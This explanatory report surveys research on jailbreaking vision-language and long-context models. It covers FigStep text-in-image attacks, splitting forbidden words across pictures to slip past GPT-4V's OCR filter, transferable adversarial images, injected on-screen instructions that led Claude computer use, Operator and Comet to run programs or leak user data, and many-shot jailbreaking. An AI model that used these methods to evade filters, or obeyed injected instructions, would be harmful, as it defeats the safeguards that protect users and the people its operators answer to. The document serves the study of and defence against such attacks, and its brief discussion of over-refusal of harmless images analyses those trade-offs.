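The FigStep researchers used GPT-4 to write 500 questions on ten topics restricted by OpenAI's and Meta's rules, and checked the questions by hand. They tried each question five times on each of six open models and counted an attack as successful if any of the five answers was harmful. People judged all the answers, 66,000 across the whole study. The average success rate was 44.8% for typed questions and 82.5% for FigStep.

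Individual models varied widely around the average. A version of MiniGPT-4 built on Vicuna, which had little safety training, rose only from 83.4% to 85.2% because it already answered most of the typed questions. CogVLM, another open model, rose from 8.2% to 87.0%. Its starting figure was low because it handled questions without a picture badly, often replying that the picture contained no such information, and not because it was safe.

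The clearest result comes from a version of MiniGPT-4 built on LLaMA-2-Chat, which Meta had trained thoroughly to refuse harmful requests. Three of the ten topics covered expert advice, which this model often gave even without FigStep. On the other seven, typed questions succeeded 5% of the time and FigStep succeeded 77% of the time.

Gong and colleagues also tested which part of the attack mattered, using 50 of their questions:

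| Input | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 (LLaMA-2) | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed question | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| All of FigStep's text, typed | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Plain question in a picture, with a request to answer it | 0% | 26% | 4% |
| FigStep | 92% | 90% | 82% |

FigStep needed both the picture and the request to complete something. Moving a question into a picture did not defeat the safety training alone, and on LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM it lowered the attack's success rate. Typing the same words instead of showing them in a picture was also much less effective than FigStep. The Base64 attack on GPT-4 likewise depended on combining two parts.

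In *MM-SafetyBench*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) compared three kinds of image. They collected 1,680 questions in 13 areas and made one image of each kind for each question, giving 5,040 text-image pairs. The first kind was a computer-generated picture of the harmful thing in the question, the second showed its name in writing, and the third combined the two. The typed text referred to the image instead of naming the thing. They tested 12 models and used GPT-4 to help judge the answers.

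For the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, the average success rate rose from 41% with text alone to 72% with the combined image. The text-only rate is high because five of the areas covered politics or legal, financial and health advice, where the model answered 79% to 95% of questions without any attack. Without those five, the averages are 11% for text alone, 16% with a generated picture, 55% with the written name and 56% with both. Nearly all of the increase came from including the dangerous object's name as text in the image.

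The two studies got different results when they warned the model about attacks. Liu and colleagues found that adding an instruction to reject malicious questions significantly reduced the attacks' success. Gong and colleagues added an instruction to check pictures for harmful text, and FigStep's success rate fell from 90% to 80% on MiniGPT-4 and from 82% to 64% on CogVLM but stayed at 92% on LLaVA-1.5. The studies used different instructions, attacks and judges. Warnings evidently helped some models but could not replace safety training that covered pictures.

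Gong and colleagues also tested a filter similar to OpenAI's. An OCR tool detected the text in 89% of FigStep's pictures, but LLaMA-2-Chat classified only 40% of the extracted text as harmful, and OpenAI's moderation tool only 30%. The filter therefore failed mainly at judging the text. OpenAI may have used stricter settings inside ChatGPT, so the 30% does not measure the performance of GPT-4V's own filter.

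### How well GPT-4V resisted

A later version of FigStep includes tests on GPT-4V with the set of 50 questions. Typing the questions worked 18% of the time, and the standard attack worked 34% of the time, even with ten tries per question. The same attack had succeeded on 82% to 92% of these questions against open models with five tries per question. Gong and colleagues attributed GPT-4V's greater resistance to OpenAI's OCR filter.

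They then tried to avoid the filter. Text in a colour close to its background raised the success rate from 34% to 52%. That is nine more successes out of 50 questions, which could partly be chance. Splitting the forbidden words between several pictures, so that no single picture contained anything objectionable, raised the rate to 70%, a difference too large to attribute to chance. One of the successful attacks dates from 5 December 2023, ten weeks after the release. Gong and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI before submitting the paper.

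OpenAI's 100% refusal rate came from a narrow test that used screenshots of complete requests, so the split pictures do not contradict it. OpenAI had trained the model on requests that became harmful only when text and picture were combined, but a request spread over several pictures was different enough to get through. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 17 recent models, reports that safeguards that check one kind of input at a time still have this problem.

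Chen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Red Teaming GPT-4V*, obtained much lower figures. They collected 1,445 harmful questions covering 11 safety policies and tested 11 models with 29 text attacks and three image attacks. The image attacks were FigStep and the computed images of Qi and colleagues and of Bailey and colleagues, both calculated on MiniGPT-4. Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to detect harmful content, judged the answers. These are the success rates, rounded to whole percentages except for FigStep's on GPT-4V:

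| Model | FigStep | Qi and colleagues' image | Bailey and colleagues' image | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 36% | 34% | 37% | 10% |
| Fuyu | 35% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 26% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| CogVLM | 16% | 10% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 15% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| GPT-4V | 0.07% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A rate of 0.07% corresponds to a single question. The best automatic text attack in the study did better against GPT-4, at 2.39%. Chen and colleagues concluded that GPT-4V was much more robust than the open models and that images were no easier a route into it than text. (Their description of the method swaps the names of the two GPT-4 versions, but only one of these accepted images, so the last row must refer to it.)

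The evidence for FigStep is good because it raised the success rate on every open model and had almost no effect on GPT-4V. The zero success rates for computed images are less informative. These images hardly worked on any model except MiniGPT-4, on which Chen and colleagues had computed them, and they performed worse than no attack on LLaVA-1.5 and Fuyu. The harmful question also remained in the typed text, where GPT-4V could recognise it. A proper test would have required an image computed on GPT-4V itself, which outsiders could not make.

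Dong et al. (2023), in *How Robust Is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, altered pictures using open models and then gave them to commercial chatbots. The pictures misled GPT-4V 45% of the time, compared with 26% for Bing Chat and 86% for the Chinese chatbot ERNIE Bot. The project's page, *Attack Bard* (2023), gives 22% for Bard and dates the GPT-4V result to 14 October. For Bard, success meant a wrong description of the picture, which is much less serious than a jailbreak. The results partly answered a question left by the work on open models. Changes computed on other models could alter what GPT-4V recognised in a picture, but there was no evidence that they could override its refusals.

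The gap between 34% and 0.07% for FigStep on GPT-4V still needs an explanation. The number of tries accounts for some of it. If every question had the same chance p of success on each try, a 34% success rate over ten tries would mean

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.34,

so p is about 4%. If some questions were easier than others, the average per try would be higher. Even 4% is more than fifty times the rate that Chen and colleagues found.

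The two studies also used different judges. In a comparison by Gong and colleagues, an automatic judge rated FigStep's success on three open models 18 to 20 percentage points lower than people did. The question sets differed as well, and Gong and colleagues' set included requests for expert advice, which GPT-4V may have given readily. Chen and colleagues tested a preview version of the model, and OpenAI may have changed its filters between the two tests. Chen and colleagues' figures were also lower for open models. For the smaller LLaVA-1.5, they found 26%, compared with Gong and colleagues' 84%.

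The two groups' absolute rates are therefore not comparable, but both found that GPT-4V resisted the standard FigStep attack better than the open models did. Chen and colleagues did not test split pictures, so their near-zero result cannot be assumed to hold against an attacker who adapts to the filter.

### Whether the release revealed image jailbreaks

Qi and colleagues showed in June 2023, before GPT-4V's release, that images could jailbreak open chat models. The press knew of this work when GPT-4V came out. The Stack's *OpenAI faces novel jailbreak risks with GPT-4v image service* described the attack in detail and presented OpenAI's tests as a response to earlier research. OpenAI had also tested screenshots of written jailbreaks before anyone outside the company could try them in ChatGPT.

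Particular forms of attack have different histories:

| Form of attack | Before 25 September 2023 | On GPT-4V afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Computed image that overrides refusals | Qi and colleagues, on open models | No success in Chen and colleagues' test |
| Forbidden request written in a picture | OpenAI, in its own tests | Gong and colleagues, 34% |
| Visible instruction that overrides the user's request | Rehberger, on Bard | Patel, by 14 October |
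| Near-invisible instruction | Rehberger, as an open question | Goodside and Feldman, by 14 October |
| Leak of chat data through a picture address | Samoilenko and Rehberger, with text | Rehberger, by 14 October |
| Forbidden words split between pictures | OpenAI, in a related form with image synonyms | Gong and colleagues, 70% |

The near-invisible instruction and the split pictures are arguably the most novel of these attacks, though both built on earlier ideas. The release did let people test earlier predictions on a widely used product, and GPT-4V could read and follow text that its users could not see.

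## Why images still get past text safety training, and what video and screenshots added

By the end of 2023, splitting forbidden words across several pictures could jailbreak GPT-4V on 70% of a small set of questions, even though OpenAI had trained the model on pictures and filtered the text in them. Researchers have proposed three causes: safety training on text may have little effect on images, a request may look harmless because its meaning is split between the picture and the words, and a filter may check only the picture or only the words. Evidence supports all three, but its strength varies by model and topic.

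### Three proposed causes

An image encoder produces vectors that need not resemble those of any word, so a model may have had little training in refusing requests that arrive as images, which is a form of mismatched generalisation. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence. The researchers computed attack images for about 30 open models, some built on safety-trained language models and some not. The attacks succeeded on every model within about 500 steps of computation and took no longer on the safety-trained ones, so learning to refuse typed requests had not made the models noticeably harder to attack with computed images.

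The encoder may also add its own weaknesses. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) points out that developers often use encoders pretrained only on images. The small pixel changes that fooled older image classifiers can then fool the encoder, which passes its error on to the language model.

The evidence is more mixed for requests written in pictures. *Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues at the AI security company Enkrypt AI, 2025) tested four models with harmful requests, both typed and in pictures, and used GPT-4.1 to judge the answers. Typed requests rarely worked. On Meta's Llama 4 models, FigStep succeeded on 75% of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, but on only 9.1% of general harmful requests. Splitting the forbidden words between pictures raised the highest rates to 89% and 40.8%,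 respectively. GPT-4o and the Chinese model GLM-4.5V were more resistant, with success rates peaking at 17% to 24% on the first group of topics.

The figures reported by Kumar and colleagues suggest that safety training on text partly carries over to pictures, although they concluded that it does not. If pictures bypassed the training completely, success rates should have been similar across topics, but requests about child sexual exploitation worked on Llama 4 only 3% to 9% of the time, even with the more advanced attacks. Meta may also have trained the models on images for some topics, which this experiment could not detect.

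The second cause is that neither the text nor the image looks harmful alone. MM-SafetyBench showed in 2023 that most of the rise in harmful answers came from moving the name of a dangerous object from the typed text into the picture. Kumar and colleagues later removed the harmful phrase from the typed request and showed it in an image instead. On GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V, this worked about as well as splitting the words between pictures.

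Models have since improved at combining picture and text. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) covers seven systems, two of which generate images. According to XSafeAI's summary page for the project, *A Safety Report*, models now do well on tests where text and picture are harmful only in combination. They do much worse on memes whose meaning depends on cultural knowledge, with safety scores as low as 44%. Some models also presented dangerous, usable details as neutral analysis of the picture.

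The third cause is the product around the model, whose filters may check only typed text or check each picture separately. Gong and colleagues avoided OpenAI's filter, which suggests that gaps in filtering explain some of GPT-4V's failures, but these gaps can't explain why open models fail when researchers run them without any filter.

Each cause needs a different fix. More safety training on images would help with the first, training on combinations would help with the second, and a filter that sees the whole conversation would help with the third. Outsiders can rarely tell which fix a commercial product needs, because they can't turn off its filters and test the model alone.

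### Whether computed images work on other models

Evidence from 2023 was mixed on whether images computed on open models also work on closed ones. In July 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues tested how well such images transfer between more than 40 open models.

They adjusted each image to make harmful answers as likely as possible. In symbols, they maximised

Σ log p(harmful answer | request, image),

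summed over many requests and over every model under attack. Claude 3 Opus then scored how harmful and how useful the answers were. Each image worked on the model it was computed on, for requests of many kinds, but hardly at all on any other model. It made no difference if the two models shared an image encoder or a language model. Computing one image on eight models at once defeated all eight and still failed on models outside the group.

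Schaeffer and colleagues then tested easier cases, using models that had started from identical components and differed only in some of their training data. An image computed on one model raised the others' harmfulness scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the original model. The image did not work at all when the target model had gone through an additional stage of training. Attacks came close to the maximum score only when the image was computed on eight near-copies of the target, which an attacker does not normally have for a closed commercial model. The researchers said they had largely failed to find transferable images despite a serious effort, but they did not claim that such images were impossible.

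*FORCE* (Lin, Paren and colleagues, 2025) offered an explanation, finding that a computed image succeeds only under very precise conditions. Changing the attacked model's weights by as little as 0.0002 could make the image fail, and two separately trained models differ by far more than that. The images also relied on fine pixel detail that carries little meaning, and on early-layer features specific to the attacked model.

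Lin and colleagues' improved method corrects for both problems, but it had little effect on large commercial models. They computed 100 images on LLaVA-1.5 for each request and counted a success if any of them worked. To count, an answer had to contain no standard refusal phrase and be labelled harmful by the HarmBench classifier, a model trained to recognise harmful answers. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 1% to 3% of requests, depending on the question set. Lin and colleagues report an average improvement of 70% over the older method on commercial models, but on GPT-5 this meant one or two more successes per hundred requests. On one set of 100 requests, GPT-5 gave two harmful answers whether each request was tried with one image or 100, which suggests that success depended more on the request than on the image.

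Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, had more success with smaller models. They rotated, scaled and moved the image at random while computing it, penalised fine pixel noise, and rewarded answers for having the right meaning instead of the exact wording. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, a single image computed on the open model Qwen2-VL raised the average success rate on five other open models from 6% to 52%. Part of this increase came from the typed text, which also told the model how to begin its answer. Without the image, the modified text reached about 25%.

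The images that transferred best had begun to show shapes resembling letters. Cui and colleagues suggest that many models recognise these shapes because developers train them to read text in pictures. If so, computed images may transfer best when they resemble the much simpler attack of putting text in an image.

The image that Cui and colleagues computed did not clearly increase harmful answers from GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 24% of requests with no attack and to 26% with the image. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate fell from 30% to 20%. The percentages are consistent with a set of about 50 questions, which would make the increase on GPT-5 a single question. The researchers suspect that the small size of the model they used to compute the image limited the attack.

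Two other groups claim much higher rates on commercial models. *Defense-to-Attack* (2025) reports 36% to 58% on Gemini using images computed on three older open models, compared with 1% to 5% for the plain requests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Connectivity*, report 41.94% on GPT-5.6 and 47.05% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-6 as the judge. They computed a continuous path of attack images between two successful ones and chose images from it.

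In addition to an open model, Zhang and colleagues used two small classifiers trained on a target model's observed behaviour. One predicted whether the target would refuse, and the other whether its answer would be harmful. In their tests on open models, removing either classifier cut the success rate on the target by 15 to 31 percentage points. The attack needs many answers from the target beforehand to train the classifiers, which Schaeffer and colleagues' images did not need. A company could in principle notice many failed attempts coming from one account.

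On the two commercial models, Zhang and colleagues compared their attack with FigStep but gave no rate for the same requests typed as plain text. Their average for GPT-5.6 also combines topics with very different rates, from 21% for illegal activity to 60% for financial advice.

| Study | Target | Computed images | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | GPT-5 | 1–3% | 0–1% (older method) |
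| Lin and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1–5% | 1–3% (older method) |
| Lin and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6–19% | 4–16% (older method) |
| Cui and colleagues | Three small commercial models | 32% | 20% (no attack) |
| Cui and colleagues | GPT-5 | 26% | 24% (no attack) |
| Cui and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 30% (no attack) |
| *Defense-to-Attack* | Gemini | 36–58% | 1–5% (no attack) |
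| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.6 | 42% | 17% (FigStep) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 20% (FigStep) |

GPT-5 gave more harmful answers when Cui and colleagues tested it without any attack than when Lin and colleagues tested it with 100 attack images per request. Both groups used the HarmBench classifier, so the difference probably comes mainly from the questions. Cui and colleagues removed the most harmful questions before testing commercial models, and a model is more likely to answer the rest.

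Schaeffer and colleagues' finding has held up reasonably well for large models when the attacker uses only open models to compute the image. *Defense-to-Attack* is the main evidence against it. Zhang and colleagues address a different case, showing that information from the target can make up for not having its weights. Their result is very recent and would be more convincing if another group repeated it with a plain-text comparison.

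Computed images transfer much better when the goal is only to make a model misread a picture. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) reports that altered images led Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o to misdescribe them in about 68% and 67% of cases, respectively. The alterations were computed using ALBEF, an older model that matches pictures with text. Any sufficiently wrong description counted as a success, whereas a jailbreak has to overcome a refusal and produce a particular kind of answer.

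### Defences and wrongly refused requests

The most direct defence is to train the model to refuse harmful requests in images, as OpenAI did for GPT-4V. But the model may also learn to refuse harmless pictures that resemble the training examples, such as a photograph of a kitchen knife with a question about sharpening it.

An attack success rate doesn't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, so a model that refused every request with a picture would score a perfect 0%. Kumar and colleagues acknowledged that overcaution might explain why GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V resisted their attacks. A fair test also needs harmless requests, preferably ones that look suspicious.

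OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and claims in its safety overview that the model handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. This claim is about requests in general, so it is not evidence of progress on images in particular. OpenAI does address image safety separately, in the vision section of its GPT-5.6 system card.

In XSafeAI's independent tests from January 2026, GPT-5.2 scored highest on image-and-text benchmarks, with 92.14% of its answers judged safe and about one in thirteen unsafe. Grok 4.1 Fast and Doubao 1.8 scored far lower. The benchmarks use fixed questions, so an attacker who adapts to a model's refusals would probably get unsafe answers more often.

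A filter that reads the text in each image, like the one OpenAI added to GPT-4V, takes little compute but has the gaps that Gong and colleagues exploited. Stricter settings would catch more attacks but also block more screenshots of news articles, history books and medical leaflets.

A more thorough filter examines words and pictures together. OpenAI uses one for ChatGPT Images 2.0, its image generator. A safety model that can reason about OpenAI's policies checks all the text and pictures given to the generator, then checks the finished image before the user sees it. Checking the output is especially useful for a chatbot that answers in text, because a harmful answer consists of ordinary words that a text filter can check, however the attacker hid the request. Running a second model adds computing time to every request.

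Even an accurate filter can refuse many more harmless requests than harmful ones, because attacks are rare. Be My Eyes users requested about 25,000 picture descriptions a day in September 2023. Suppose five of these were attacks, and a filter caught all five but also blocked 0.5% of the harmless pictures. It would block about 125 harmless pictures a day, or 96% of all the requests it refused. A second filter with the same error rate could double that number if it made its mistakes on different pictures. Most of the people affected would be blind and unable to look at the pictures themselves.

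Developers could also blur, compress or resize each picture before the model receives it. Lin and colleagues found that computed images are fragile, which suggests that this should disable many of them. However, Zhang and colleagues report that their images still worked after resizing, compression, cropping and blurring. Written words remain readable after all of these changes, so the measure offers little protection against text-in-image attacks.

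### Video

Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in about an hour of video, on 15 February 2024, at first for a limited group of testers. The following month, Jinmin Li and colleagues published what they called the first attack designed for video chat models. They slightly altered a fraction of the frames in a video, which caused open models to answer questions about it wrongly or produce garbled text. The attack made these research models less accurate but did not override any refusals.

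Many models process a video as a series of still pictures, often about one per second, together with the soundtrack. A written instruction in one of these frames is therefore a text-in-image attack delivered by video. This report would count a video attack as a new failure class only if it depended on something that still pictures lack, such as motion or the order of events. A request spread across several frames comes closest, because no single frame would reveal it. Even this has a precedent, since GPT-4V's answers already depended on the order of several pictures in 2023.

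Video does make attacks harder for people to notice. A viewer may miss a sentence that appears for a fraction of a second in an hour of film, while a model that happens to process that frame can read it. Filtering every frame would also multiply wrongful refusals. If a filter wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless pictures, the chance that it flags at least one of the 60 frames from a one-minute clip is

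1 − 0.995⁶⁰ = 26%.

Neighbouring frames look alike, so their errors would tend to occur together and the actual figure would be lower. It would still be well above 0.5% for a clip with several different scenes.

Video has received much less attention than still images. Jain and colleagues surveyed 65 studies of attacks and weaknesses in models that accept several kinds of input. Of these, 58 involved images or video, nine involved audio, and only four specifically targeted video. The survey excludes papers that haven't been peer reviewed, so it probably misses some of the newest work, but that alone can't explain such a large imbalance. A low number of known video failures is therefore weak evidence that models handle video safely.

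### Screenshots and agents that act

On 22 October 2024, Anthropic released a public test version of computer use, which lets Claude operate a computer. The model receives a screenshot, chooses an action such as clicking or typing, and gets a new screenshot showing the result. It repeats this until it determines that the task is finished. Anything visible on the screen becomes part of the model's input, including text that strangers wrote in web pages, emails and advertisements.

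Anthropic warned at the release that such text could override the user's instructions, and Rehberger demonstrated this two days later. He directed Claude to a web page with instructions to download and run a program, and Claude followed them. The program connected the test computer to a server he controlled, giving him remote access.

Similar failures appeared in 2025 in browser agents, which visit websites and complete tasks on a user's behalf. OpenAI released Operator on 23 January, and on 17 February Rehberger showed that instructions on a web page could make Operator copy a user's private details from one site to another. Perplexity, an AI search company, launched its Comet browser on 9 July. On 20 August, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, described how attackers could use text on a web page to take control of Comet's assistant.

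The August attack on Comet used only the text of the page. On 21 October, Artem Chaikin and Shivan Kaj Sahib of Brave published a version that worked through screenshots. Comet let users take a screenshot of a page and ask about it, and the assistant followed instructions in text so faint that people could hardly see it. Goodside had shown the same weakness in GPT-4V two years earlier, so it was already known when Perplexity released Comet.

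The harm that an injection could do grew between 2023 and 2025. A chatbot that follows a hidden instruction can mislead its user or, through a flaw like the one Rehberger found in ChatGPT, leak the conversation. An agent may be logged in to the user's email, bank and shops. An injected instruction can make it send a message, buy something or install a program, and the user may not be watching. The attacker does not need access to the user's accounts, because the agent already has it when it opens the attacker's page.

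As with other prompt injections, refusal training offers little protection, and the agent has to keep track of whose instructions it is reading. This is especially difficult on a screen because users want the agent to follow some on-screen text, such as the instructions on a form they ask it to fill in.

An attacker may not need to write any instructions. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) studies altered images that make agents ignore price limits. Images computed on one open model worked on GPT-4o 13% to 16% of the time, while images computed on two to four models worked 41% to 45% of the time. In a preliminary test of different image encoders, the attack succeeded 82% of the time on the version of CLIP used as the reference and 39% to 52% of the time on three others.

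These rates fit the other evidence on transfer, which shows that attacks that cause misreadings transfer to large commercial models far more often than jailbreaks do. A chatbot that misreads an image usually gives a wrong description, which the user may notice, but an agent that misreads a screenshot may spend the user's money before anyone checks the image.

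## Longer context windows and the discovery of many-shot jailbreaking

Longer context windows let users place more examples before a request. Developers enlarged the window from a few thousand tokens to a million between May 2023 and February 2024, and on 2 April 2024 Anthropic published a jailbreak that used the extra room. Most of the explanations for failures with pictures do not apply to long prompts, because filters can process them as easily as short ones.

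### From 4,000 to 1,000,000 tokens

At the start of 2023, the typical context window was about 4,000 tokens. On 11 May, Anthropic raised Claude's from 9,000 to 100,000, or around 75,000 words. *Introducing 100K Context Windows* (Anthropic, 2023) describes a test in which the company changed one line of *The Great Gatsby*, gave Claude the whole novel and asked it to spot the difference. In July, Anthropic offered the same window on a public website with Claude 2. Willison (2023), in *claude.ai*, reported uploading a 34,000-token file and getting a workable summary.

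According to Willison's *Introducing Claude 2.1*, OpenAI overtook Claude in November with GPT-4 Turbo, which accepted 128,000 tokens, and Anthropic responded with Claude 2.1, which accepted 200,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro raised the maximum to 1,000,000 in February 2024.

The last column below estimates how many examples of an assistant answering a harmful request would fit in each window. Anthropic's longest prompts of this kind had about 70,000 tokens. If they contained 205 examples, the largest number in its published table, each example averaged about 340 tokens.

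| Date | Model | Window (tokens) | Examples that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Typical model | 4,000 | 12 |
| Until May 2023 | Claude | 9,000 | 26 |
| May 2023 | Claude | 100,000 | 290 |
| June 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo 16k | 16,000 | 47 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 128,000 | 380 |
| November 2023 | Claude 2.1 | 200,000 | 590 |
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,000,000 | 2,900 |

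### A theorem about long prompts

The month before Anthropic enlarged Claude's context window, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour that a model has even a tiny probability of showing. Their result gave a theoretical reason to expect problems from longer windows.

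They describe a model as a mixture of two components, one that behaves badly (P₋) and one that behaves well (P₊). Before the model reads any prompt, the bad component has a weight of α:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

Suppose an attacker fills the prompt with sentences typical of the bad component. Each sentence is evidence that the text comes from that component, and the model shifts its weights accordingly, much as a person might revise a guess about who wrote a letter while reading it. Let β be the least amount by which a sentence favours the bad component on average, measured in natural logarithms. When α is small, the log odds of the bad component after n sentences are on average at least about

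βn − log(1/α).

The two components therefore have equal weight after roughly (1/β) × log(1/α) sentences. To bring the model's average behaviour to within a margin ε of the level assumed for the bad component, on a scale from −1 to +1, the theorem gives a prompt length of

n = (1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4).

In an invented example with α = 2 in a billion, β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 4.7, so five sentences are enough. If further safety training made the bad component a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need only 1.4 more sentences. The required length depends on the logarithm of α, so training that makes a behaviour rare without removing it gives little protection in this model. The example's α and β values fall within the ranges Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's LLaMA models.

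The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The bad component must behave badly after every possible prompt, and each new sentence must keep providing evidence for that component, however long the prompt already is. An extension of the proof allows this evidence to weaken gradually. A model that learned to recognise a long run of bad examples and refuse to continue it would violate these assumptions. The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable prompt exists, not that every long prompt is dangerous.

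In a later revision of the paper, Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023. Nobody can extract the components of a real model, so they trained a copy of the 13-billion-parameter chat version to be disagreeable and used the copy's sentences to prompt the original. The original began to produce disagreeable statements after about three sentences, close to the length they had estimated. Starting the prompt with an instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

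They also estimated that β was five times larger for the safety-trained model than for the same model before safety training. From this they conjectured that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out.

Wolf and colleagues noted that a limit on prompt length could in theory act as a safeguard. Longer windows weaken that safeguard. But a developer could not have used their theorem to predict that 100,000 tokens would be dangerous when 9,000 had been safe, because the estimated prompt lengths were only a few sentences, which fit in any window.

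Another of their results is closer to Anthropic's later work. In a real conversation, the model's own polite replies become part of the prompt and count as evidence for the good component, so an attacker has to write more. An attacker who writes both sides of the conversation in advance avoids this problem.

### Jailbreaks with a few examples

Other researchers had already put such invented conversations into short prompts. Rao, Vashistha and colleagues proposed the method in *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* in May 2023 and called it few-shot hacking. In October, Wei, Wang and Wang (a different Wei from the lead author of *Jailbroken*) studied it in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, calling it In-Context Attack. According to Anthropic, they found that the attack could work even when the examples and the final request were about different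 subjects.

Long conversations had also caused trouble without any deliberate use of examples. Anthropic mentions Sydney, the model behind Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose behaviour drifted during long conversations in early 2023 until Microsoft limited their length. Later that year, Millière's position paper *The Alignment Problem in Context* discussed the safety risks of in-context learning.

By the end of 2023, the public record included the basic attack, a theoretical reason to expect it to grow stronger as prompts got longer, and an example of drift in a real product. It was still unknown how well the attack would work with hundreds of examples on commercial models.

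### Anthropic's three tests

Cem Anil led Anthropic's study, and researchers from several universities took part. The team gave each model a single prompt containing an invented dialogue, in which an assistant complied with one request after another, followed by a final request for the model to answer. Each exchange counted as one shot. They ran most of their experiments on Claude 2.0 and tested it in three settings.

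The first test used malicious requests in four categories. Anthropic used a model without refusal training to write about 2,500 unsafe questions per category, and people checked 200 from each. Claude 2.0 classified each answer as a refusal or potentially harmful, and its labels matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 test cases.

The second setting used yes-or-no questions that measured traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. The third used 568 harmless questions and counted how often the model insulted the person asking.

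These are the shares of malicious requests that Claude 2.0 answered in a potentially harmful way, rounded from the table in the Anthropic paper's conference version:

| Shots | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 8 | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| 32 | 4% | 18% | 8% | 12% |
| 64 | 14% | 37% | 33% | 31% |
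| 128 | 29% | 51% | 64% | 40% |
| 205 | 39% | 73% | 68% | 57% |

Anthropic wrote that the attack did not work at all with five shots but worked consistently with 256. The first claim is accurate for malicious requests. With up to eight shots, the model was judged to have answered at most three requests in 256, few enough that the judge's errors could explain them. "Consistently" is more generous, since the model still refused more than half of the requests about violence and hate with 205 shots.

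Anthropic also reported that the harmful response rate had not plateaued at nearly 70,000 tokens. In three of the four categories, the rate rose by 10 to 21 percentage points between 128 and 205 shots, which supports this. In the fourth, discrimination, it rose by only three points, or about eight answers out of 256, which is compatible with a plateau.

In the other two tests, the attack needed fewer examples or succeeded more often. Claude 2.0 insulted users more than half the time after about eight examples and more than 90% of the time after 256. On the personality questions, it gave the undesirable answer almost every time once the prompt contained more than 128 examples.

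Anthropic also used the personality test to compare models from different developers, covering Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5 Turbo with a 16,000-token window, the November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B. With around 128 examples, all five gave undesirable responses close to 100% of the time. This is good evidence that the weakness was not specific to Claude, but it is weaker evidence of danger, because a one-word "yes" to a statement that a psychopath might agree with harms nobody. The much lower rates for malicious requests were measured only on Claude 2.0.

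### How general the attack was

An attacker who wants dangerous information usually cannot write correct examples of it, so Anthropic tested requests about deception using examples on other subjects. Examples from the discrimination category alone failed, but a mixture of all the other categories worked about as well as examples of deception. For requests in most of the remaining categories, a mixture of other subjects worked less well than matching examples, though it still became more effective as examples were added. Anthropic suggested that a sufficiently long and varied prompt might become a "universal" jailbreak for any request, which the results make plausible but do not demonstrate.

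Anthropic tested models of five sizes from the Claude 2.0 family and found that larger models tended to need fewer examples to be jailbroken and learned faster from each additional one. This worried the researchers because the most capable models could do the most harm. They did not disclose the sizes. They tested only one family, so the trend may not hold for models that other companies trained differently.

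The attack also produced more harmful answers at every prompt length when combined with a jailbreak based on competing objectives, the conflict that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt had described. Adding a string of computed characters, which could jailbreak some models without any examples, helped greatly when the prompt contained no examples but much less when it contained many.

A separate part of the team repeated the main experiment with its own code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. With 128 shots, the attack succeeded against Claude 2.0 on 31% of 200 requests. The best earlier attack that HarmBench's creators had tried on this model succeeded on 2%. Combining many-shot jailbreaking with other attacks raised the rate to about 40%.

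The difference between 31% and 2% is unlikely to be due to the judge. Anthropic used GPT-4, whose labels matched HarmBench's 91% of the time and were usually stricter when they differed. However, the researchers took their examples from harmful answers that HarmBench had published for the same set of requests, and not every attacker would have such answers available. They called the experiment an unofficial attempt at replication. It rules out some coding errors, but replication by a group with no connection to Anthropic would have provided stronger confirmation.

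The basic attack required an API, the interface that lets programmers send text to a model, because the ChatGPT and Claude websites did not let users insert an invented conversation history. It was therefore a greater concern for companies building products on these models than for people using the chatbots, although Anthropic did not rule out more elaborate versions for chat websites.

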